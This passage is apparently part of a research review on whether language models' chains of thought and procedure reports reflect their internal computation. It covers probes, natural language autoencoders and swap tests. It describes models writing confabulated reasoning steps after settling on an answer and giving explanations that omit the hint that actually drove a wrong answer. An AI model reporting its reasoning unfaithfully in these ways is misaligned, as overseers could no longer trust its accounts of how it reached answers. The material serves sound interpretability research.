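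Before the boundary, models sometimes assigned high confidence to another answer and later dropped it. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same mathematics problem several times, its temporary answers were mostly the same across attempts, which suggests that they are part of a real search. Chains with temporary answers were also more than twice as long as chains that went directly to the final answer.

The researchers also tested the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent. Changing 50 percent of the numbers lowered these rates to 27 and 72 percent, respectively.

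Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, but the last figure is hard to reconcile with that. More than a quarter of the answers changed even though everything up to the boundary was intact. The model may have copied an altered answer from the end of the chain, as Garcia's small models often did. The model therefore doesn't need the later text to reach the answer, but tampering with that text can still change the answer.

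### How often the text and the activations agree

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when nine open models committed to an answer internally and when they wrote it down, using seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a reasoning chain, they used the logit lens to obtain the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as internally committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also recorded whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by then. Their agreement score is the share of steps at which the model had both committed internally and written the answer, or had done neither.

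The average was 61.9 percent, but results varied widely between tasks. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.4 percent on a set of symbolic logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 4.4 percent on ProsQA, a planning task. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved 98.3 percent of the ProsQA problems, but its written reasoning was still a poor guide to when the answer formed, because its text and its internal signal agreed at only 32.9 percent of steps.

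Li and colleagues classify 58.0 percent of about 168,000 mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the text continues while the internal signal barely changes. Two experiments suggest that these steps contribute little. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and cutting a chain at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

The internal measure tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own, so it misses cases where the model settles early on a wrong answer. If the model then writes ten more steps, the probability of the correct answer stays low and the correct answer never appears in the text, so every step counts as agreement. The logit lens can also miss a commitment if the answer is not among the tokens that the model is about to write. Comparisons with Patchscopes, which agreed with the lens on about three quarters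 of steps, suggest that the lens misses commitments more often than it detects ones that aren't there.

The 58.0 percent can't be read as the share of mismatches in which a model had clearly reached the answer early. The signal would also barely move if it stayed low after the text had stated the answer. Li and colleagues report that 85 percent of their confabulated steps occurred without "premature convergence", their term for a signal that settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. The experiments with cut and replaced text are better evidence that many of the steps were unnecessary.

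### Decisions that precede the first written word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on activations from just before the first word of reasoning. The probes predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, such as a search function. On two sets of requests, they scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every case with a tool call ranks above every case without one. Accuracy fell early in the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the late one more than 80 percent of the time.

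A decision to call a tool is simpler than an answer, and the request itself may reveal it. In some examples the list of available tools could be empty, and a probe might detect that rather than the decision. The researchers therefore also tried to change the model's decisions. They subtracted the average activation before "no tool" responses from the average before "tool" responses, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference from the activations while the model ran. At the strongest setting, between 11 and 79 percent of decisions changed, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

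In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. With the added activation, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action and did so. The researchers knew that the added activation had changed the decision, but the chain of thought gave a different reason. They added the activation throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

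### Whether the later steps are checks

Steps that a model writes after settling on an answer might still check it. A successful check leaves a correct answer unchanged, as would text that does no checking. Suppose a model settles on 100 answers, 95 of them right, then checks them all and corrects four of the five mistakes. The later steps leave 96 answers unchanged but still remove most of the errors.

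The commitment studies are poorly suited to finding such checks. If checking overturns an answer, the method of Scalena and colleagues will usually treat the first answer as a temporary guess and place the boundary later. The steps after the boundary are therefore mostly checks that found no error, if they were checks at all. Scalena and colleagues accept that these steps may serve purposes their method does not measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for later questions. To assess a model's report that it checked its answer, an examiner needs to find cases where the model first settled on a wrong answer and measure how often the later steps corrected it.

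Phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" may not always reflect real checks. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. The 215 chains where the probe was confident throughout had 2.0 such steps per hundred, compared with 4.5 in the others. They write in their summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but a rate about twice as high doesn't support so strong a claim.

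The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the window length and the threshold for counting a shift. Scalena and colleagues also found plenty of hedging after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b. So backtracking in a chain is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but a particular "wait" does not show that it changed its mind at that moment.

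### Activations described in English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers used in the case of the rigged calculator, do not need a list of possible answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two further copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

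FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always giving the average activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text rather than the activations. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving far from that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the variance explained, so most of the information does not seem to be in a hidden code.

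The descriptions can reveal something that affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the descriptions mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then reconstructed an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

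One objection is that the reward may not show whether a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. Suppose a description reads "a sum whose answer ends in 5, where the model is carrying a 1". If the first half is enough to identify the activation, the reward is the same whether the second half is true or false. Even if mentioning a carry improves the reconstruction, that may be because the word tends to appear near sums, not because the model is carrying.

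An experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B supports the objection. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compares an ordinary autoencoder with one initially trained on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, the ordinary autoencoder explained 70 percent of the variance. The second explained 68 percent, although 99.3 percent of its claims about the text were false. One likely reason is that the false descriptions usually still quoted the last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text explained 67 percent.

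The ordinary autoencoder was also inaccurate, with only 7.6 percent of its claims true of the text. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 did better, according to the same article. It explained less of the variance (61 percent), but 64 percent of its claims about themes and 24 percent of its claims about details were true. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee a true description. These counts cover only claims that someone can check against the text, and no comparable count exists for claims about what the model is doing.

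In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method's developers advise reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and confirming findings by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They also state that the method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements, which are what a procedure report describes. A description that mentions carrying gives an examiner a reason to look for a carry in the network, but cannot confirm the report.

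### Values that are readable but unused

The main limit of all these methods is that a value can be readable from a model's activations even if the model didn't use it to get the answer. When a model sums the numbers from 1 to n, every running total can be worked out from n, so an activation that contains n has enough information to recover them all. Some are also easy to read, such as the total just before the last addition, which is the final sum minus n. If a model sums the numbers from 1 to 100 with the formula n(n+1)/2 and its activations represent both 100 and 5,050, a linear probe can subtract 100 from 5,050 and find 4,950, a running total that the model never computed.

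Timing gives some evidence of the procedure, because a model that kept a running total would compute 4,950 before 5,050. But a network may compute a value early and never use it, or use it only for something else, such as predicting a later word. To find out whether the answer depends on a value, the examiner has to change the value and see whether the answer changes.

Li and colleagues did this for the final answer. They took the direction in the activations that favours the answer token and reduced each activation's component along it. In the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, this switched up to 55 percent of ProsQA answers between right and wrong. They tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect. The weakest removes the component exactly, and the other three reverse it, which is a much more drastic change. The result supports the view that the signal influences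 the answer, but the experiment did not test the steps that led to it. Testing a report of carrying requires changing the carry inside the network and checking whether the next digit changes by one.

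## Swapping internal values to test a claimed algorithm

To change a carry inside a network, an examiner needs to know which activations represent "no carry". The network produces them when it processes a sum that doesn't carry, so the examiner can copy them from that run. This is called an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value from one input with the corresponding value from another. The examiner then compares the network's new answer with the answer the claimed procedure would give after the same change.

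Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed this into a general test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Applied to a procedure report, it has five steps:

1. Write the report as a causal model, which is a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.
2. Propose a place in the network for each intermediate variable, such as one layer's activations at one token.
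3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
4. Run the base again, but overwrite the activations at the proposed place with those from the source.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

In one example, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. The causal model has two intermediate variables, S = x + y and w, which is a copy of z, and its answer is S + w. With the base input 1, 2, 3, the answer is 6. With the source input 4, 5, 6, S is 9, so swapping that value into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. If the network's output matches the model's after such swaps for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes such an algorithm as a faithful simplification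 of the network's low-level details.

This test is more selective than a probe. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also studied BERT, an earlier language model, which they had trained to judge how two sentences are logically related. With probes, they could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every place they tried, but when they swapped values, only a few of those places affected the answer as expected under the algorithm.

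### Measuring agreement

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap) ÷ (all pairs tested)

An IIA of 50 percent may not be evidence for the claimed algorithm. Suppose an examiner swaps the carry between random two-digit sums. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so the base and the source have the same carry about half the time. In those cases the swap shouldn't change the algorithm's answer, and the network's output will match it even if the chosen place has no effect on that output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to pairs on which the swap should change the output.

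### Finding a value spread over many neurons

A network may represent a variable across neurons that also represent other variables. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations represents the carry, and their difference represents something unrelated. The base activations are (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source activations are (0, 2), with a sum of 2 and a difference of −2. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the source gives (0, 1), which changes both properties. To swap only the carry, the examiner must use the source's sum of 2 and keep the base's difference of 2, which gives (2, 0).

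Distributed alignment search finds such combinations by learning a rotation, a new set of perpendicular axes for the activations. The examiner swaps the values along some of the new axes and leaves the rest alone:

new activation = base + R Rᵀ(source − base)

Here the columns of R, each of length 1, are the axes to swap. Training adjusts R, without changing the network, until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, the full rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Such a flexible search can fit accidental patterns, so the examiner has to measure IIA on pairs not used in training.

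### Column addition and two paths under the same swap

The following constructed example applies the method to Claude's report about 36 + 59. In column addition, let t be the total of the ones column. The tens digits are 3 and 5, so

answer = 10 × (3 + 5 + carry from t) + last digit of t

In the two-path procedure, let d be the final digit and e the estimate of the sum:

answer = the number ending in d that is closest to e

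Without a swap, both procedures give 95. The swap uses 31 + 52 as the source and inserts the result of its ones column, 1 + 2 = 3. In column addition, t changes from 15 to 3 and the carry disappears, so the answer is 83. In the two-path procedure, d changes from 5 to 3 but the estimate near 92 stays the same, so the answer is 93.

An output of 83 would still be ambiguous, because the source, 31 + 52, also equals 83. If the swapped activations contained the source's whole answer, the network might just output that. The source 11 + 22 = 33 avoids this problem because it has the same ones digits but different tens digits. The table shows what to expect from several swaps of the ones result, assuming the estimate is the base's true sum.

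| Base | Source | Column addition | Two paths | Source answer copied whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 31 + 52 = 83 | 83 | 93 | 83 |
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 11 + 22 = 33 | 83 | 93 | 33 |
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 19 + 29 = 48 | 98 | 98 | 48 |
| 34 + 56 = 90 | 19 + 29 = 48 | 98 | 88 | 48 |

The third row is the earlier journal citation example, where the same replacement changed Claude's predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This shows that Claude uses the lookup feature there, but not whether Claude carries a 1. Column addition would give 1998 because both pairs of digits carry a 1. The two-path procedure would also give 1998 if its estimate is above 1993, the midpoint between 1988 and 1998.

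The last row shows that the same replacement would make the procedures give different answers on a different base problem. In 34 + 56, inserting the result of 9 + 9 changes the final digit from 0 to 8. Column addition still carries a 1 and gives 98, but choosing the number closest to 90 that ends in 8 gives 88.

For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues describe reversing features instead of inserting a pair without a carry. When they reversed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, Claude's answers spread over a range of 5. Column addition without a ones result would have neither a final digit nor a carry, so its answer could be anything from 80 to 99. The two-path procedure would still have its estimate, which would keep the answers close together. The narrow range therefore fits the two-path procedure better. So does the earlier finding that the estimate near 92 mostly survived when the researchers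 reversed the final-digit features. However, a reversed feature may put the network in a state that no real sum produces, so these results are less conclusive than an output of 93 after a swap would be.

Baeumel and colleagues came closer to the ideal test when they swapped Llama's units group, inserting a ones result with a carry into a sum that has no carry, 347 + 231 = 578. The answer shifted towards 572 instead of 582, which counts against column addition. But the shift doesn't clearly support two paths, because 578 is almost as close to 572 as to 582.

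### Four algorithms for one task

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, were the first to apply learned rotations to a large general-purpose language model. They used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. In each prompt, they gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and asked it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time.

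The researchers wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly, so correct answers could not distinguish them. For each algorithm, they searched for a place where swapping an intermediate value had the predicted effect.

| Algorithm | Value swapped | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then the upper | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
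| Check both limits, then combine | The results of both checks | 86% | About 50% |
| Compare the amount's distance from the midpoint with half the width | The midpoint | 70% | About 60% |
| Treat the range as one unit | The range | 72% | About 60% |

A constructed pair shows how the predictions differ. In the base, the range is $2 to $6 and the amount is $3. In the source, the range is $4 to $8 and the amount is $7. Both answers are yes. Replacing the base's lower-limit result with the source's changes nothing because both amounts pass that check. Replacing the base's midpoint with the source's changes it from $4 to $6. The base amount is then $3 from the midpoint, which is more than half the range's width of $4, so the answer becomes no.

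If Alpaca had reported comparing the amount with both limits, these results would support that report. They would give much less support to a report of measuring the distance from the midpoint, because the IIA for that procedure was 70 percent and a random rotation already achieves about 60 percent.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the rotations worked in new conditions. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 reached an IIA of 95 percent on the range $2.51 to $5.51. For the algorithm that checks both limits, IIA was still 83 percent when they added irrelevant text or asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. As a control, they repeated the search on a network with random weights, which could not do the task. Some rotations in that network reached 69 percent, but their IIA fell to zero in the new conditions.

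On the inputs that Alpaca got wrong, IIA for the same algorithm was 71 percent. Alpaca may therefore have been checking both limits in many of those cases too. If so, a report that it checked both could be faithful even though the answer was wrong.

### Months, sums and carries in Llama

Feucht and colleagues reached much higher accuracies in a study of months, weekdays and hours, where they swapped individual parts of a question inside Llama-3.1-8B. For example, they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer from June to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the starting point and of the number of steps both had an IIA above 95 percent. After that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the network had begun to combine the starting month with the number of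 steps.

They then swapped values between different tasks to test what the combined value was. If Llama moved around a twelve-month cycle, it would store sums of 9 and 21 in the same way, because both lead to September. When the researchers copied the stored value into an ordinary addition prompt, the two cases gave different numbers. The output matched the ordinary sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, the swap often produced the correct sum, which is 30 for "twenty months after October".

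Tests for a carry in the same model have been less successful. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs the base sum 17 + 25 = 42 with the source sum 30 + 47 = 77. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 percent of such sums right, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned rotations do not find a carry variable in it.

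Sutter and colleagues obtained the predicted answers with a slightly more flexible map, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated axes. But when they removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that the map picked out, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Llama evidently did not need this supposed carry to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

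The failure of the rotations doesn't prove that Llama never carries. Wu and colleagues point out that their search can miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way, and that researchers can test only the algorithms they think of. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also used a learned swap, found no support for a simple account of carrying, and gives the same warning about negative results. More flexible methods can find variables that rotations miss. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better in a competition based on the benchmark. But a match found with a more flexible map is weaker evidence, because such a map can fit more algorithms to the same network.

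### Reports that are true of only some inputs

An intermediate IIA can arise in at least two ways. Suppose a network follows the claimed procedure on 84 percent of inputs, and a swap succeeds when both the base and the source are in that group and fails otherwise. The IIA is then 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70 percent. It would also be about 70 percent if swaps succeeded 70 percent of the time on every input. The report is true of most answers and false of the rest in the first case, but roughly describes all of them in the second.

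In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then swapped its internal values to test which two it added first. Swaps could isolate each of the three numbers up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, no hypothesis about the order was fully accurate. The hypothesis that the model added the first two numbers first fitted best, probably because it reads from left to right.

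They therefore combined several causal models, each covering a different group of inputs. For example, a combined model might add the first two numbers first when x is at most 3, the last two first when x is 4 to 6, and all three at once otherwise. The last option specifies no intermediate steps, so it is always accurate but uninformative. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs that a more specific model covers the strength of the hypothesis. Increasing the strength usually reduces the IIA.

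They also trained the model to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". A model can evaluate the bracket and then reverse the result, or rewrite the expression as "X or not Y" and evaluate that. In layer 10, no individual causal model achieved perfect IIA on more than half of the inputs. Two combinations of models raised this to 75 and 88 percent. When the researchers required an IIA of only 80 percent, the individual models covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference. A lenient threshold can therefore hide that a network treats different inputs differently.

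These groups fit well partly because the researchers used the swap results to choose them. A fairer test is to predict which group a new input belongs to, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for large groups of inputs that are almost all connected to each other. They then train a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups.

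One of their examples has two formulas with identical outputs:

(A and B) or C

(A or C) and (B or C)

They trained GPT-2 small on this function using only inputs and answers, and it reached 99.7 percent accuracy. At one place in the network, swapping what they took to be the final answer had an IIA of 78 percent. Sorting the inputs explained this score by showing that the place contained only C, which equals the final answer whenever "A and B" is false. They then found another place where swapping "A and B" worked almost perfectly. The second formula never computes that value, so they concluded that the model used the first.

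Their experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how a report can be true of some answers and false of others. The model read ten descriptions, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered questions about them with over 98 percent accuracy. They hypothesized that it found the relevant description by its position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions, but IIA was 90 percent among new questions about the first three descriptions or the last one. If Gemma reported finding an answer by position, these results would support the report well for the second description but not for the sixth.

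High accuracy within a group can also be uninformative. When Li, Tan and colleagues tried to isolate Llama-3.1-8B's representation of the language spoken in a city, the overall IIA was 14.3 percent, but it was about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, which would also happen if the swap had no effect. The researchers concluded that the learned axes did not represent language in general.

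A procedure report is usually about one answer, so an average over many inputs may not show whether the report is true. The examiner can keep that question as the base and vary only the source. For Claude's report about 36 + 59, the examiner would insert the ones results of many other sums and check whether the tens digit falls by one whenever the inserted result has no carry.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises IIA for requiring researchers to specify an algorithm before they have studied the network, and for comparing only final outputs. The first objection matters less here because the report supplies the algorithm, though it has to be specific enough to test. An examiner can swap the values named in "I added the ones and carried the 1", but has nothing to swap if the report is only "I worked it out step by step".

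## When an internal match with the claimed algorithm is misleading

A false report can pass a swap test. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means the network responded to swaps as the claimed algorithm would. But a rival algorithm might predict the same responses, and a flexible enough search can find a match that has little to do with how the network normally works.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

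Language models are too large for anyone to check every possible account of how they work, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A".

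Researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched a network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, and there were 159 perfect matches in all. Matches that differ only in location don't matter here, because a procedure report doesn't specify neurons. But the two algorithms use different steps, and a report of either one would have passed this test.

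They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from the network. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR on their own, then labelled each neuron with a logical operation that fitted its activations. Each sub-network had 536 consistent sets of labels on average, or about 45,500 in total. For example, suppose a neuron adds inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if every activation above 0 counts as "true", but "A and B" if only 2 does.

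As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches per network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of matches, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from such small networks may not apply to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

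Some tests distinguish between rival explanations better than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Deleting B leaves the output correct, which suggests that the network needs only A. Deleting A instead suggests that it needs only B. But when the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both matter.

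Similarly, if the rigged calculator had worked properly, an examiner who tested only Claude's own calculation or only the tool's output could have wrongly concluded that the one they tested was the only source of the answer.

### A flexible map can make any algorithm fit

Swap tests often use a learned map, such as a rotation, to find values spread over many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can take any form, any algorithm for a task will match any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

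- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

These conditions are roughly true of many language models. The theorem works because an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm in place of the network. The map converts activations into new values, the examiner replaces some of the base input's values with the source input's, and the inverse of the map converts the result back into activations. Since every input has its own activations, the converted values can identify both the base and the source. The mixture usually corresponds to no real input, so the inverse can convert it into whatever activations produce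 the algorithm's predicted answer.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. The researchers therefore trained non-linear maps on Pythia, a family of small open language models. The task was to work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The algorithm under test checks the order in which the names appear. Its IIA was close to 100 percent even in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

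Restricting the map, for example to linear functions, makes the test more informative because the map is then much less able to carry out the algorithm itself. With linear maps, the algorithm came close to a perfect match only once the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, was fully trained, and IIA roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But using a linear map assumes that the network stores the relevant values linearly, and if it doesn't, the examiner may miss an algorithm that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a map that is neither too flexible nor too restrictive.

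New inputs can expose some false matches if they differ enough from the training inputs. The maps for random networks had worked on new sentences that reused names from training. When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a match in the random network, but the non-linear map still worked perfectly in the trained network.

### How a network that never carries can pass a test for carrying

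Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe how a map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations. Inputs separate by some property along the first, which they call the discriminative direction. Shifting activations along the second, the steering direction, changes the output. The map uses the first direction to control the second, even though the network never does.

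The following constructed example shows how this could make a false report of carrying look true. Suppose a network uses the two-path procedure, and let t be its estimate of the sum divided by 10. The activations also contain a value c, which is 1 if the ones digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but the network never uses c. An examiner's linear map replaces t with a new value:

d = t − c ÷ 2

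The examiner replaces c with its value from the source sum, keeps d, and recalculates t = d + c ÷ 2. In the base sum, 27 + 64 = 91, c is 1 and t is 9.1, so d is 8.6. The source sum, 18 + 11, has no carry, so its c is −1. After the swap, t is 8.6 − 0.5 = 8.1. The estimate is now 81, and the network outputs 81.

Column addition would give this same result if the carry were removed. The same map would work for every pair of sums, so column addition would get an IIA of 100 percent even though the network does not use it. If the examiner had swapped c and left t alone, the answer would have stayed at 91.

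In one real case, described earlier, a map slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to find a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, but removing the relevant part of the activations hardly affected addition. To see why the map worked, the researchers moved activations to many points on the plane it had picked out and recorded how the answers changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the other changed the answer by 10. In a comparison case, where the subject's number determines the verb's form, each sentence already lay in the region that produces its own verb form.

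The researchers also deliberately created matches that make no sense. In Pythia-1B, they found a map under which a subject's gender controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule. In Llama, they linked the carry to changes other than 10. An examiner can use algorithms like these as a control. If the same type of map fits them too, a good fit for the claimed algorithm is little evidence that the model uses it.

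The researchers proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has both directions and the inputs are separated clearly enough. They proved a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. But a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, which they acknowledge is hard to define in a deep network. Gender and verb number are obviously unrelated in this sense, but this is much less obvious for a carry and the tens digit, so the case against the carry in Llama depends partly on the other evidence.

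### Plausible explanations of random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for those that would appear significant by chance.

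Similar mistakes occur in research on neural networks. The article cites work in which probes recovered information from random networks and sparse autoencoders, which look for interpretable features, found plausible ones in them. Its proposed remedy is to apply the same method to networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies of the model with random weights. The examiner then calculates

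p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) ÷ (1 + the number of random copies)

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the real model, p is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 0.05.

The researchers applied this test to probes on BERT. Probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 copies with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The words themselves carry much of this information, and enough of it survives random layers for a probe to detect it.

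A random copy shows how well a probe can do without any learned computation, but it does not represent a rival procedure. A trained network that adds by two paths could easily beat its random copies on a test for carries, so comparing it with them could not distinguish it from a network that carries. The article also suggests other comparisons, such as resetting a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. Each tests something different, so researchers should state which one they used and why.

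### Testing whether an explanation uses the cause of the answer

Eftekharizadeh applied this type of control to after-the-fact explanations. A sentence about an expert's choice often led the three main models to a wrong answer, but their explanations rarely attributed that answer to the expert. The internal tests were meant to determine whether the computation behind an explanation still depended on the expert's choice.

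The model had to explain the same wrong answer, X, in both versions of the prompt. The expert had chosen X in one version and a different wrong option, Y, in the other. If the computation behind the explanation depends on the expert's choice, changing that choice should affect the computation through the activations under test.

Eftekharizadeh used an attribution test to look for a small set of components with a large effect on the explanation. On one group of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of random components of the same types. On a separate group, the ratio was 1.85, below the preset minimum of 2. The effect was also too small compared with its variation between questions.

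In a transport test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that chose the answer into the run that explained it. This clearly changed the explanation's output, moving the measure by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had chosen Y moved it almost as much, by 0.189. Apparently, almost any inserted activations would have changed the output, whichever option they represented.

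The recovery test came closest to success in the three main models. Eftekharizadeh learned directions in the activations that represented the expert's choice, and they accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the relevant variation on new questions. This is unsurprising, since the choice is written in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh then erased the learned direction while the model was preparing its explanation and measured how much the probabilities of the explanation's next word shifted, as a fraction of the shift from changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

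The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28 percent of the full shift, but it was statistically clear and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction did not represent the expert's choice. Erasing this direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The test failed because the rule required this share to be reliably below 50 percent. It would have looked like a success if the random direction had been the only control.

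A control can also mislead if it changes the activations by a different amount than the edit it is compared with. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activations that lies along it, and the size of that part may vary between directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edits for the scrambled direction were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those for the real one, so edit size does not explain the failure. The control was still imperfect because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options appeared together during fitting.

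The two Qwen models failed for other reasons. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the only clear effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01 percent of the full shift.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test. This version replaced the activations' value along the direction with the value from the prompt in which the expert had chosen Y, instead of erasing the direction. The effect met every criterion, though it was only 0.047 percent of the full shift. The edits were also about three times as large as those for the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those for the random one, which could explain why they had more effect.

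The design also allows another explanation. Changing the expert's choice from X to Y also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining, so the model may have been responding to the disagreement instead of the particular option. Eftekharizadeh recorded the result as a pass without changing the criteria, and reported both alternative explanations alongside it.

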